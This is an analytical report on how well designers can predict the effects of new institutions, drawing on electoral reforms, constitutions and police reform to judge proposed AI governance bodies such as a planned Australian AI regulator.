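# How predictable are the effects of new AI governance institutions? Evidence from designed political institutions

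## What it means to predict the effects of an institution

Institutional design is the writing of rules, offices and procedures to change how people and organisations behave. Constitution-writers and electoral reformers have practised it for centuries, and governments have now begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. On 10 November 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced a regulator for the companies that build the most capable AI models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly, or face significant penalties.

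Anyone who has to vote on a new AI governance institution, fund it or work in it must decide how much to trust its promised effects. AI institutions have very little track record. Electoral systems, power-sharing deals and constitutions have a longer one, and their designers often wrote down what they intended, so we can compare the results with the plans. The comparison with AI governance is plausible, since GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, a short survey of the year 2020, described much work in the field as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions that will shape later decisions.

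A designed institution is a body or set of rules that identifiable people deliberately created at a known time. John Locke's constitution for the Carolina colony is an example. English common law is not, because it grew by custom. Most social institutions have simply grown, as the philosopher Karl Popper remarked, but Goodin replied in *On Constitutional Design* (1997) that constitutions are an exception, since particular people choose their clauses with a purpose in mind.

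This report considers four kinds of designed institution. An electoral system is the set of rules that turns votes into seats. South Africa, for example, used closed party lists in very large districts in 1994. Consociation is power-sharing between social groups through joint government, mutual vetoes, proportional shares and self-rule. Bosnia has had a version since the 1995 peace accords, with a three-person presidency and a veto for each community over bills it considers destructive of a vital interest. A constitution sets out how a state makes and changes all its other rules. Fiji adopted one in 1997 after three commissioners travelled the world to consult specialists (Reynolds, *Constitutional Medicine*, 2005). An AI governance body is an organisation that makes, applies or checks rules for AI. Examples include Australia's planned regulator, testing institutes, company oversight boards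 and international panels.

### From a rule to its results

In 1998 Venezuela's Congress passed a criminal code that barred police from arresting people "for investigative purposes", which had been their normal practice. Officers would now need a warrant or have to catch the suspect in the act. Faguet (2025) reports in *Complexity in Institutional Reform* that the arrest rate then fell by more than 80 per cent, while police killings rose from between 100 and 200 a year to more than 1,000. These figures come from Hanson and Kronick (2024), who conclude in *Official Vigilantism* that some officers killed people they could no longer arrest or detain.

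The case illustrates three kinds of effect that designers usually don't distinguish in their promises. The direct effect of a rule is what the rule itself brings about. Here, a routine kind of arrest became unlawful. A behavioural response is what people and organisations do differently because of the rule. Venezuelan officers made far fewer arrests, as the drafters wished, and some of them began killing people. A distant effect depends on several behavioural responses in sequence. The reformers had promised better policing, fewer abuses and a climate that investors would like, which required the police to learn forensic investigation, prosecutors to build cases and judges to run a new kind of trial.

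A forecaster in 1998 could have tried to predict the direction of an effect, its size, or whether the designers would reach their goal. The direction of the effect on arrests was easy to predict, because a ban on most arrests was very unlikely to increase their number. The size was harder to predict, because it depended on how closely police would obey the ban. It was harder still to predict whether abuses would decline, as the designers intended, because the forecaster had to know what else officers could do to a suspect and what their chiefs would reward.

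A prediction becomes less certain with each step in such a chain. Suppose a distant effect needs four behavioural responses and the designer is 80 per cent sure of each. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. Real responses are rarely independent (one well-funded training programme may secure several at once), but a distant effect can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

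Colombia passed similar reforms a few years later. Arrests dropped steeply there too, with little backlash from the police. Faguet credits Colombia's spending on retraining officers, hiring prosecutors and building courtrooms. Venezuela had paid for almost none of this in the 18 months between enacting its code and applying it. Someone predicting Colombia's results from Venezuela's would have been right that arrests would fall but wrong about the effect on abuses.

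"Robust" and "backfire" need strict definitions, because loose ones would fit almost any case. A design choice is robust if it moved the outcome in the intended direction in most cases, and if those cases differed in ways that could matter, such as wealth, violence or the strength of parties. Three successes in three rich democracies would not be enough. A design backfires if it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. Venezuela's code backfired on police abuse, if Hanson and Kronick are right about the cause. Pakistan's decentralisation under General Pervez Musharraf failed but did not backfire. Citizens made little use of the new local governments, and the civilian government that replaced Musharraf closed them in 2008. Colombia's elected governors, introduced in 1992, had a side effect. They opened up regional politics as intended, but they also helped to destroy a two-party system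 that had stood since the 1840s.

Both tests presuppose a goal, and politicians tend to have more than one. Faguet distinguishes the stated goal of a reform from the private goals of the people pushing it. Rwanda's government switched its schools to English in 2008, citing the needs of trade and development. Most teachers could not speak English, the government gave them no training, and literacy fell. Faguet adopts the interpretation that the real purpose was to displace a French-speaking Hutu elite, and that training would have kept that elite in their jobs. He calls reforms of this type "designed to fail", and argues that their bad results are systematic and therefore foreseeable.

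This argument has some merit, but fourteen chosen case studies can only establish that the pattern exists, not how common it is. Nor could anyone have forecast an event from a motive that scholars reconstructed afterwards. The mismatch between the stated goal and the means provided is more useful for judging a bill, because a missing training budget, for example, is visible on the day of the announcement, whatever the minister privately wants. The stated goal is also a better measure of success than the private motive, because it is public and dated.

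### Why the record is hard to read

Countries choose their institutions for reasons that also affect how things turn out. *The Limits of Institutional Engineering* (Waldner, 2009) uses a vaccine example to explain how this selection problem weakens most studies of constitutions. If doctors gave a new vaccine only to wealthy people and then found less disease among them, better food and housing might explain the whole difference. Similarly, a country whose leaders are already willing to compromise may adopt the constitution that experts recommend, and then stay peaceful because of that willingness rather than the constitution.

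Even a large correlation between an institution and an outcome can mislead people about the institution's effect. Parliamentary democracies have lasted on average more than twice as long as presidential ones, and for years scholars took this as evidence that presidential government is fragile. A later analysis, which Waldner reports, found that presidential systems had more often followed military dictatorships, and that democracies that follow military dictatorships collapse more often whatever their form. Once the researchers accounted for this, the independent effect of presidentialism disappeared.

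Selection also affects which cases enter a study. A sample of post-war constitutions includes only countries whose warring parties agreed to write one, and they may have agreed because no side expected to win by fighting. The sample would then leave out countries where one side still hoped for victory.

Relying on famous failures is misleading in a similar way. After Angola's civil war, mediators brokered a settlement that included a winner-take-all presidential election. José Eduardo dos Santos beat Jonas Savimbi by 49 per cent to 40 in September 1992, Savimbi's side had nothing to gain from opposition, and the war resumed. Reynolds plausibly blames the design. But to know how dangerous the rule is, one would also need to study the post-war countries that held such elections and stayed peaceful, and few articles cover those. Collecting successes is no better. Waldner examined the plans that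 scholars drew up for Iraq before and around the invasion of 2003, and found that each element rested on at least one democracy where it had seemed to work, a standard that almost any proposal could meet.

Without experiments, researchers mostly compare countries with each other or compare one country before and after a reform. The two methods can give different estimates of the same rule's effects. A comparison between countries mixes the rule's effects with those of every other lasting difference between them, from income to old hatreds. A before-and-after comparison holds those differences constant, but it includes the effects of whatever else happened in the same years. It also often covers only the first election or two after the reform, while countries that have lived with a rule for generations show how people behave once they have fully adapted.

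Whether a reform appears to have worked can depend on when it is judged. Uruguay's two traditional parties added a second round to presidential elections, partly to keep a rising left-wing party, the Frente Amplio, out of power. In 1999 the Frente Amplio won the first round and lost the second, as they had planned. Argentina's economic collapse then pulled Uruguay into the worst crisis in its history, voters punished the governing coalition, and the Frente Amplio won the next election outright and the two after that. In 2000 the reform had served the traditional parties well. By 2010 it seemed to have ruined them, although much of the damage came from Argentina's collapse.

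Timing also makes effects hard to judge, because governments often reform just after something has gone wrong. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the new regulator as a response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. If such breaches are rare, the following year will probably look better with or without a regulator. Mandatory reporting biases the figures in the other direction, because the number of known incidents can rise while the true number falls. It helps to combine the two methods by comparing the change in Venezuela with the change in Colombia, instead of comparing their levels, but this assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed in parallel.

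### Can institutions be engineered?

Constitutional engineers are the most confident that the effects of institutions can be predicted. They reason that politicians want office and the rules determine what wins office, so changing the rules will change what politicians do. Giovanni Sartori, an Italian political scientist, named the approach in the 1990s with his book *Comparative Constitutional Engineering*. Arend Lijphart and Donald Horowitz, its best-known practitioners for divided societies, share this premise but disagree over whether to guarantee each group a place in government or to reward politicians who win votes across group lines. Waldner quotes a contributor to a forum on Iraq who thought that politicians respond to electoral incentives "with remarkable predictability".

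Few engineers would go so far now. Goodin claims only that good general principles make good outcomes much more likely, and he warns against copying foreign models without adapting them. Reynolds compares the constitutional expert to a physician who must diagnose before prescribing, and he concedes that most social scientists now hope to manage an illness more than to cure it. Malawi is his example of misdiagnosis. In 1994 reformers and donors saw a contest between a dictator and democrats, so they left a winner-take-all system and a strong presidency in place. The real division was regional. In the 1994 election and the next, 99 per cent of the vote went to three parties, each based in a different region, and the rules shut two regions out of power.

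Constitutional designers disagreed about nearly every component of their blueprints for Iraq. Some proposed a parliamentary system and others a presidential one. One proposed drawing federal boundaries along ethnic and religious lines, and another warned that this might lead to ethnic cleansing. Reynolds could answer that someone had misdiagnosed the country, but that answer is weak because it is available after every failure. Forecasts would count as evidence that designers can predict an institution's effects if the designers wrote them down before it was adopted, along with their diagnosis of the country, and if the forecasts then came true in countries that have little in common.

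Popper accepted that people could improve institutions by design if they worked in small steps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that a planner who remodels a whole society will cause many unintended consequences and be unable to tell which change caused which. This is partly because of what Popper called the human factor: people staff every institution, and no plan fully controls them. The "piecemeal engineer" therefore changes one institution at a time, watches the effects and adjusts.

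This advice is attractive, but institutions interact, so the best setting for one may depend on the others. Goodin borrows from economics the theory of the second best, which holds that if one feature of an ideal arrangement is missing, all the others may need to change. Small steps can also create people who block the next step. Peru elected regional governments in 2002 but postponed giving them money and administrative powers until the regions had merged into larger ones. The new governors would have had to campaign to abolish their own jobs, and the reform went no further. What counts as small is also less clear than it sounds, since Popper himself at first classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. His position would be stronger with evidence that reforms made in stages, with a review after each, end up closer to their goals than packages adopted all at once.

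Friedrich Hayek raised a deeper objection, about what any designer could know. The economist argued in the 1940s that no planning office can collect the knowledge a society depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is local, short-lived and hard to put into words. *Institutional Design, Social Norms, and the Feasibility Issue* makes a related argument about politics: people who agree on the facts and on values may still disagree about whether a design is feasible, because feasibility depends on local and tacit knowledge. *Against Design*, by Devins, Koppl and colleagues, goes further, arguing that nobody can list in advance even the possible uses of a rule. For example, American judges read Congress's power over interstate commerce broadly in the civil rights cases of the 1960s. That reading then provided legal support for the drug law of 1970, which the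 authorities have used disproportionately against African Americans.

This example concerns a distant effect that passed through courts, legislatures and police forces, so it does not show that near effects are equally hard to predict. Venezuela's drafters could not have known what every officer was thinking, but they could have asked a few police chiefs what would happen on the streets. If Hayek's followers are right, expert forecasts should do no better than chance even for effects one step away, and consulting the people affected should improve those forecasts only a little.

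Paul Pierson, an American political scientist, shifts attention from what designers know to what they are trying to do. Pierson, in *The Limits of Design*, criticises his colleagues for explaining institutions by their effects, as though someone must have intended whatever an institution now does. The sociologist Bob Jessop, introducing the Polish translation, Pierson's *Ograniczenia planowania*, counts four limits in the argument:

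- Designers may choose what seems appropriate over what would work.
- They often have short time horizons, especially near elections.
- The effects may be unpredictable.
- Politics has no equivalent of profit and loss, so errors may go uncorrected.

Institutions also persist because people invest in them and adjust their expectations to them. Pierson thinks design can still succeed. Designers may care about long-run results and foresee them well enough, or people may correct an institution as they learn how it works, which requires that few people can veto a correction. A fair test would compare bodies that get quick feedback and can act on it with bodies that cannot. If Pierson is right, the first group should get closer to its goals over time, while the second should stay as its founders left it.

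The last position is that institutions have little effect of their own. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, illustrates it with a basketball game between a team of seven-footers and a team of people barely over five feet tall. The rules are fair and the referee is honest, but everybody knows the tall team will win. Lowering one basket would help the short team, but the tall players decide the rules. Przeworski argues in *The Last Instance* that if only institutions that suit the powerful can survive, then institutions merely pass on the effects of underlying conditions. Institutions copied from elsewhere should then work less well, and he cites a study that found imported legal systems less effective than home-grown ones. Some may do harm. Przeworski suggests that making badly paid judges independent of politicians makes them cheaper to bribe, because they no longer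 have to share the money with a politician. The American Interest's *Do Defective Institutions Explain the Gap* (2006) argues similarly that very different formal institutions can work in the Americas, and that even the best will fail without support from the surrounding society.

Waldner makes this testable. Institutions might cause stability, or they might only indicate it, as a falling barometer indicates a storm without causing it. He also allows that they might do both, strongly signaling existing attitudes while changing outcomes only slightly. If institutions are only indicators, different rules should give similar results under similar conditions, and the same rule should give different results under different conditions. This fits reasonably well with Iraq, where the main parties fought over the constitution much as they had fought before it existed.

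If institutions only transmit the power of the powerful, it is hard to explain why some rules hurt the people who wrote them. Colombia's Liberals held the presidency and controlled Congress when they introduced elected governors, and they expected to dominate the new posts, but the reform weakened the old parties, including their own. Przeworski himself does not take the extreme position. He concludes that institutions and conditions shape each other, so researchers can at best hope to measure the influence in each direction.

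## Separating what a rule does from how people respond: the record of electoral reform

Przeworski thinks researchers can hope at most to measure how institutions and conditions shape each other, and this is easiest to do with elections. For every election, officials publish both the votes cast and the seats each party won, so researchers can study how people voted separately from how the rules converted their votes into seats.

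A designer can borrow this separation for any institution, by writing out the chain from the rule to the goal and marking each link as direct or behavioural. New Zealand's electoral reform is good practice. Until 1993 New Zealanders elected their parliament from single-seat districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins. In a referendum that year they chose a mixed-member proportional system, which gives each voter one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. Parties keep the districts they win and then receive extra seats from national lists until their total matches their share of the party vote. Advocates of proportional systems commonly promise more choice, higher turnout and more trust in politics. The chain from the rule to those promises looks like this:

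1. Parties' shares of seats move close to their shares of votes (direct).
2. Small parties run more candidates, because they can now win seats (behavioural).
3. Voters who had settled for a large party switch to a small one they prefer (behavioural).
4. People who felt ignored start voting and trust parliament more (behavioural, and dependent on everything above it).

The link between a rule and an effect is direct if the effect would still happen with everybody behaving exactly as before. Electoral researchers can test this by recounting the votes from an old election under the new rules. If AI companies were given a duty to report incidents, failing to report would directly become unlawful, but there would be no reports until companies changed their behaviour.

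### Duverger's two effects

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger made this distinction famous in the 1950s. His "mechanical effect" is how electoral rules turn a given set of votes into seats, usually with a bonus for large parties and a penalty for small ones. His "psychological effect" is how voters and politicians respond. Voters abandon parties that have no realistic chance of a seat, and politicians who expect this don't run, or join a larger party. Duverger concluded that single-seat districts tend to produce two-party systems and that countries with multi-seat districts tend to have more parties.

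*Election indices* (2018), a reference collection, gives two measures for national elections that show the effects. Suppose three parties win 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the votes, and 60, 35 and 5 per cent of the seats. The Gallagher index of disproportionality takes the gap between votes and seats for each party (15, 0 and 15 points), squares the gaps, adds them, halves the total and takes the square root. The index here is 15, and a perfectly proportional result would score zero. The effective number of parties is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 2.7 for these votes and 2.1 for these seats.

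The drop from 2.7 to 2.1 is the rule's direct effect. If supporters of the smallest party stopped voting for it, that behavioural response would change the 2.7 figure at the next election.

Duverger's two effects are asymmetrical. Restrictive electoral rules hold down the number of parties, but permissive rules only allow more to form. New parties still need politicians who want to start them and voters who want to support them.

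### Predicting the number of parties from two numbers

In *Predicting the Number of Parties*, Taagepera and Shugart (1993) tried to forecast party systems from electoral rules alone. They work out the lowest and highest logically possible values and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the estimate. In a district with M seats, between one and M parties can win seats, so the estimate is the square root of M. With nine seats, one would expect about three parties to win at least one.

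The same article has a related model for whole parliaments. The version that researchers now use comes from the pair's later book, *Votes from Seats*, where *The Seat Product Model of the Effective Number of Assembly Parties* (2017) is the central chapter. The model is

N = (M × S)^(1/6)

where N is the effective number of parties in parliament, M is the average number of seats per district and S is the number of seats in the whole assembly.

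The exponent of one sixth comes from two steps. If the whole country were a single district, the guess for the number of parties winning at least one seat would be the square root of S, the number of seats in the assembly. If one ordinary district stood for the whole country, the guess would be the square root of M, the number of seats in that district. A country divided into districts should lie between these, so the model uses their geometric mean, (M × S)^(1/4). The effective number of parties must be smaller than this count because parties are unequal in size, so the model raises the count to the power of two thirds, which gives (M × S)^(1/6).

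Britain has one seat per district and 650 seats in the House of Commons, so the model gives the sixth root of 650, or about 2.9. The Netherlands elects all 150 members of its lower house in one national district, so M and S are both 150 and the model gives the sixth root of 22,500, or about 5.3.

Both predictions were far off for recent elections. In 2024 Labour won 411 British seats, the Conservatives 121 and the Liberal Democrats 72, which gives an effective number of parties of about 2.2. The Dutch elections of 2023 and 2025 gave about 7 and 8. The model does correctly imply that the Dutch parliament will be much more fragmented than the British one.

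British rules could also produce a much more fragmented parliament. More in Common's *Elections MRP*, a projection based on polling after the 2024 election, had Reform UK, the Conservatives and Labour tied at 24 per cent of the vote, with 180, 165 and 165 seats respectively. The effective number of parties in that parliament would be about 4.6, twice that of 2024, with no change in M or S.

The model predicts averages better than single elections because it takes the geometric mean of the upper and lower limits and uses no other information. Leaders, scandals and wars push each result above or below that mean, and these effects partly cancel out across many elections. Taagepera and Shugart accept the scatter as the room that institutions leave for politics. In a single country, though, the effects may all go in the same direction for decades. In 1993 Taagepera and Shugart tried to explain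 why single-district countries such as Israel and the Netherlands had fewer effective parties than their formula for districts predicted, and suggested that ambitious politicians join large parties to get into cabinets. Today the Dutch parliament has more parties than the national formula predicts. The model works well for comparing two proposed rules but poorly for predicting what a given parliament will look like in five years.

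Researchers are still revising the seat-product model. *A Solution to the Seat-Product Problem* (2024) argues that the model's predictions are too high because it works from the size of the largest party alone. Correcting this should bring the British prediction closer to the 2024 result, but it would make the Dutch prediction less accurate. Hanretty's *Electoral districts as samples from the national population* (2025) addresses results within districts. The older method relied on a coefficient that Shugart and Taagepera themselves called "baffling". Hanretty instead treats the members elected in a district as a random sample from the national parliament. His predictions are between 2 and 45 per cent more accurate, depending on the outcome being predicted. His method also gives the expected spread around each prediction, which a designer needs at least as much as the prediction itself.

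A more serious limit is that the original model suits simple systems with a single tier of seats, as *A dynamic seat product model* (2026) notes, while many modern reforms, such as New Zealand's, create two tiers. New Zealand's old parliament had 99 single-seat districts, for which the model gives 2.2 effective parties. Treating the new 120-seat parliament as one national district would have given 4.9, a rise of nearly three. The best available estimate of the actual effect, discussed below, is a rise of 1.6 that later shrank to about one. The simple formula leaves out the rule that a party must win 5 per cent of the vote, or one district, to share in the list seats.

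### What happened after reforms

*Electoral reform in Europe since 1945* (Renwick 2011) surveys the changes that European democracies have made to their electoral systems. Its supplement, *Electoral System Change in Europe since 1945*, explains how Renwick chose and classified them. A reform counted if it changed the formula for allocating seats, or if it changed the average district size, the national threshold or the size of the assembly by at least 20 per cent. He judged a reform's direction mainly from the rules. A higher threshold, for example, makes a system less proportional. When a package included changes in both directions, as Iceland's did in 2000, he classed it as mixed. So "as intended" here means roughly "in the direction implied by the new rules".

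*The short-term effects of electoral reforms* (Lago and Martínez i Coma, 2022) reports that the direct effect was fairly reliable in Renwick's data. Disproportionality rose at the first election after 18 of the 22 reforms that aimed to reduce proportionality, and fell after 21 of the 24 that aimed to increase it. In total, it moved in the intended direction after 39 of the 46 reforms, or 85 per cent.

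The number of parties, by contrast, moved in the expected direction only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce, though the published counts need a correction. Lago and Martínez i Coma write that the number fell after 11 of the 22 "proportional" reforms and rose after 13 of the 24 "majoritarian" ones. Two sentences earlier, they count 22 majoritarian reforms and 24 proportional ones, so the labels were almost certainly swapped. With the labels corrected, the number of parties moved in the expected direction after 24 of the 46 reforms. If the printed labels are right, the figure is at most 22.

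Even the direct effect failed seven times, because disproportionality depends on the votes as well as the rules, so a behavioural response can shrink, reverse or enlarge the effect. In Poland, the response enlarged it. After an election in which 29 parties won seats, Polish politicians passed a less proportional law in early 1993. Many small parties still ran separately and won no seats. Disproportionality rose by around 14 points to almost 18, far more than it would have if those parties had merged in time. The direction of the change was predictable without a theory, but its size depended on how quickly party leaders understood the new rules.

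Lago and Martínez i Coma also assembled their own stricter sample of 43 reforms in 22 countries between 1945 and 2020. Each was a switch between basic types of electoral system, or between types of mixed system. They compared the last election under the old rules with the first under the new ones. The median change in disproportionality was a rise of 3.7 points after majoritarian reforms and a fall of 4.5 points after proportional ones. After controlling for the age of the democracy and its ethnic diversity, the average difference between the two kinds of reform was nearly 10 points.

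The effective number of parties winning votes hardly changed. The median change was a fall of 0.14 after majoritarian reforms and a rise of 0.12 after proportional ones. Half of the 16 majoritarian reforms reduced the number. Among the proportional reforms, ten increased it and nine reduced it.

By the definition used here, changing how votes become seats is a robust way to raise or lower proportionality. Proportionality moved as intended in most cases, in old and new democracies and on several continents. Such a change isn't a robust way to alter how many parties people vote for, at least by the next election.

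The selection problem probably explains some of this disappointing record. Parties often adopt proportional rules because voters have already begun to desert the large parties, in which case much of the fragmentation comes before the reform. Lago and Martínez i Coma set this worry aside because they study only places that did reform, but that doesn't seem to remove the problem. If small parties already do well in the last election under the old rules, fragmentation has less room to increase in the first election under the new ones.

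The two authors' own explanation is that the two kinds of reform depend on different people to act. After a majoritarian reform, small parties that can no longer win tend to run anyway, because politicians learn by trial and error. Voters can still reduce the number of parties by abandoning the hopeless ones, if they know which those are. After a proportional reform, voters can do little until somebody founds a party worth voting for, which takes a division in society that the existing parties neglect, money to advertise and some kind of organisation.

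They test this with turnout. People who always vote know more about politics than occasional voters, so a low-turnout electorate should be better informed on average and quicker to adapt. After majoritarian reforms, the change in the number of parties correlated strongly with turnout at the previous election (0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The reforms reduced the number of parties where turnout had been below about 72 per cent. After proportional reforms there was no such correlation.

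This is ingenious, but it rests on 16 majoritarian reforms, and low-turnout countries differ from high-turnout ones in many other ways. The supporting survey comes from New Zealand, where 61 per cent of people who had voted in 1993 knew that the party vote mattered most under the new system, compared with 45 per cent of abstainers. The survey does not show that this knowledge changed how people voted. New Zealand's reform was also a proportional one, for which the theory predicts that turnout makes no difference.

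### Norway's quick response and its slow fading

Norway's reform of 1919 is strong evidence that people respond to electoral rules, even though the coin-toss record might suggest otherwise. Before the reform, Norwegians elected their parliament from single-seat districts, with a second round where nobody won a majority. From the 1921 election, they used party lists in districts of three to eight seats. *Electoral Reform and Voter Coordination* (Fiva and Hix, 2018) compares the votes cast in 91 of the old districts before and after the change, over seven elections between 1909 and 1927.

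The effective number of parties immediately rose by about one, and most of the increase came from a single new party. An association of farmers had run candidates in about a fifth of the districts in 1918 and won three seats. Six months after parliament passed the reform, the association decided to form the Farmers' Party, which ran in about four fifths of the new districts in 1921 and won 17 seats. A split in the Labour Party also added to the count, but it was mostly over how to respond to the Russian Revolution, so it can't be attributed entirely to the reform.

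Voters also changed their behavior. Under the old rules, Conservative and Liberal voters had an incentive to unite behind whichever of their two parties could beat Labour locally. In one city district in Nordland, for example, many Liberals had probably been voting for the Conservative to keep Labour out. Proportional rules removed that incentive, and voters returned to the party they preferred. The Liberal vote fell most where the Liberals had been far ahead of the Conservatives, and held steady or rose where they had been far behind. Fiva and Hix looked for the same pattern between every other pair of elections in the period and did not find it, which makes the reform a much more likely cause than a general trend.

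Within two years, voters and politicians both did what Duverger would have predicted. A national count of parties would have missed part of this, because Liberals returning to their party in one district offset Conservatives returning to theirs in another. So when a study finds no effect on the number of parties, people may still have responded to the reform in ways that cancelled out in the total.

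Norway's farmers were unusually ready to respond. Their association was more than twenty years old, it had candidates and members, and its leaders understood what the new rules offered. The general lesson is that people respond fast if they are already organised and have something to gain. *Between Science and Engineering* (Htun, Powell and colleagues, 2013) similarly concludes from a wider review that context changes the effects of electoral rules in specific and systematic ways. This is encouraging for designers, because they can find out beforehand who is organised.

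A fast response may not last. In *Dynamic Effects of Electoral Laws*, Ward studied New Zealand's switch to the mixed-member system and a smaller Norwegian reform of 1989, which added eight seats to compensate parties that had won too few district seats for their share of the vote. To estimate what would have happened without the reforms, he built a "synthetic control" for each country, a weighted average of countries that did not reform, chosen to resemble the reforming country before its reform. Synthetic New Zealand is 47 per cent United States, 22 per cent Belgium, 19 per cent Ireland and 12 per cent United Kingdom. This average tracked New Zealand's party system closely before 1996, and leaving out the United States does not change the conclusion.

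The effective number of parties winning votes in New Zealand was at first one higher than in its synthetic control, but the gap had shrunk to 0.02 by 2006–2010. In Norway the gap grew to about two parties over 10 to 15 years and then also closed. The number of parties in parliament, however, was still about one higher than the control in New Zealand, and 0.75 higher in Norway, at the end of the period. In both countries, the reform's direct effect on seats therefore lasted longer than the behavioural response seen in votes.

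Ward's method assumes that the timing of reform was unrelated to where the party system was heading. That is a strong assumption in New Zealand, where voters were already turning away from the two main parties. Two cases also can't establish a general pattern. Still, the result matters for anyone who plans to evaluate a new institution after its first year or two, because early success may fade if people are responding out of curiosity or protest.

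### Italy, Japan and New Zealand

In the 1990s, voter anger led three established democracies to adopt different mixtures of single-seat districts and party lists. New Zealand's list seats make the overall result proportional. Japan filled 300 seats from single-seat districts and another 200 separately from lists. Under its previous system, each person voted for one candidate in a district with several seats, so members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had to compete against one another, often with favours and money. Italy, which had elected its parliament proportionally, moved three quarters of the seats to single-seat districts in 1993 after major corruption scandals.

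| Country | Goal | Kind of link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Seats in line with votes | Direct | Achieved, and it lasted |
| New Zealand | More votes for small parties | Behavioural | Rose from 30 to 38 per cent, then fell to 31 |
| New Zealand | Higher turnout | Distant | Slight rise in 1996, then historic lows |
| Japan | No more contests between candidates of one party | Mostly direct | Achieved in the single-seat districts |
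| Japan | Two parties alternating in government | Behavioural | One clear change in 2009, undone in 2012 |
| Japan | Citizens re-engaged after corruption | Distant | No lasting rise in turnout |
| Italy | Fewer parties | Behavioural | Not achieved |
| Italy | Left and right alternating in government | Behavioural | Achieved from the mid-1990s |

Reformers did best on their direct goals and had mixed results on the behavioural ones. Italy is the most instructive case because one behavioural goal succeeded and another failed for the same reason. As the reformers expected, small Italian parties could not win many single-seat districts alone. But they could make a larger ally lose a seat by running against it. So the parties formed two big coalitions before each election and divided the districts among their members, giving the small partners some safe seats. This gave voters a choice between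 two possible governments, as the reformers wanted, but it also helped the small parties survive. The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, warns that politicians have shown a remarkable ability to adapt to reforms in ways reformers did not foresee, sometimes to preserve the status quo and sometimes to transform the system, and the Italian parties did both.

Even for the successes, it is hard to tell how much the reforms contributed. Italy's old governing parties were collapsing under criminal investigations when the new rules arrived, and that collapse would have made alternation in power possible under almost any electoral system. In Japan, a party broad enough to defeat the Liberal Democrats did not win until 2009 and lost power in 2012, so whether the reform looks successful depends on the year it is assessed, as it did in Uruguay.

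### Turnout and trust

Reformers' most ambitious promises concern effects furthest removed from the rule itself, such as higher turnout. Countries with proportional systems have higher turnout on average. Blais and Carty put the difference at 8 percentage points in a study of 24 countries, while Blais and Dobrzynska found 3 points across 91. In *The Limits of Electoral Reform*, Bowler and Donovan (2013) asked whether countries that switch get the same benefit. They checked reformers' promises against what happened in the same place before and after the change.

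They found very little. Turnout in New Zealand rose slightly at the first election, then continued its long decline. When Britain began electing its members of the European Parliament proportionally in 1999, turnout was the lowest on record. It recovered in 2004, but local elections took place on the same day, and some regions were trying out postal voting. Italian turnout fell faster after the country moved away from proportional rules in 1993, as advocates of those rules would expect, but it kept falling after the country moved back in 2005.

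The book's results on trust are more mixed than its reputation suggests. The share of New Zealanders who said that members of parliament were out of touch fell from 61 per cent in 1993 to 52 per cent in 1999, and the share who felt they had no say also fell substantially. But attachment to parties weakened, and satisfaction with democracy was lower at the two elections after 1996. Some of the improvement could be due to the economy, which was recovering from a severe recession over these years.

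Bowler and Donovan's best evidence comes from four Australian states, where they can compare states with each other as well as before and after a reform. New South Wales had elected its upper house proportionally since 1978. South Australia switched to proportional rules in 1975, Western Australia in 1989 and Victoria in 2006. In the three states that switched, small parties won seats only after the change. But their vote share grew at about the same gradual pace in all four states, whatever the rules, except for a jump in South Australia in 1975.

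Ron Johnston, a geographer who studied elections, objected in a review of the book that the effects may not be immediate. Johnston has a point, which the two authors partly concede in a footnote. They say that if corruption is a learned habit, a new rule might need a generation to change it, while parties' efforts to mobilise voters should have an effect fairly quickly. Taagepera (2002), in *Designing Electoral Rules and Waiting for an Electoral System to Evolve*, advises countries to keep the same rules for at least three elections, though many replace them sooner.

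The objection holds up badly for votes. Small parties did not surge late in South Australia, where the record covers 35 years after the reform, or in Western Australia, where it covers nearly twenty. Ward estimates that the effects in New Zealand and Norway came early and then faded, the reverse of what we would expect if the objection were right. The objection holds up better for trust, because the New Zealand surveys that Bowler and Donovan cite cover only the first few elections under the new system. Three elections take about nine years in New Zealand, so those surveys stopped at about the point where Taagepera would have begun to judge the effects.

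The method's larger weakness is that a chart of New Zealand's turnout can't show what turnout would have been without reform. That is the right comparison, because turnout was falling in many democracies. Turnout also moves by several points between elections for many reasons, so the 3-point effect implied by the larger of the two cross-country studies could easily go unnoticed. Japan is a doubtful test as well. Bowler and Donovan describe its new system as more proportional, but most of the new seats were winner-take-all, and under the old system a small party had often needed fewer votes to win one of a district's several seats. Their evidence is good enough to reject the claim that proportional representation transforms citizens, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

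Johnston's stronger reply is that in 2011, after five elections under the new system, New Zealanders voted to keep it, and by a larger majority than had adopted it. The reform looks like a failure if judged by turnout and satisfaction, but voters may simply have wanted a parliament that matched their votes, and they got one. Bowler and Donovan admit that researchers tend to study turnout and satisfaction because these are easy to measure. There would be much less to argue about if the reformers had said in 1993 which effect they cared about most, how they would measure it and by what year it should appear.

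## Working out how those affected will adapt

Politicians who rewrite electoral rules know their rivals and voters, can pay for polls, and find out at an election within a few years whether their own party gained. If anyone can predict how people will adapt to a new rule, these politicians should be able to, and governing parties that change the rules should usually gain.

In Europe, governing parties that changed the electoral rules usually haven't benefited. Researchers matched a list of reforms to the results of 319 elections in 30 democracies between 1960 and 2014. The rules had changed before 84 of those elections. The data contained 2,990 observations, each covering one party at one election. For each party, the researchers calculated how much its seat bonus (its share of seats minus its share of votes) changed from one election to the next. The bonus fell by an average of 1.37 percentage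 points for governing parties that had changed the rules, and rose by 0.10 points for all other parties. The largest gain for a reforming party was 7.4 points, in Slovakia in 1994. The largest loss was 22 points, in Lithuania after changes in 1999 and 2000.

Rajnai's 2026 study of almost all democratic elections between 1974 and 2017 found that reforming parties had no discernible advantage over others.

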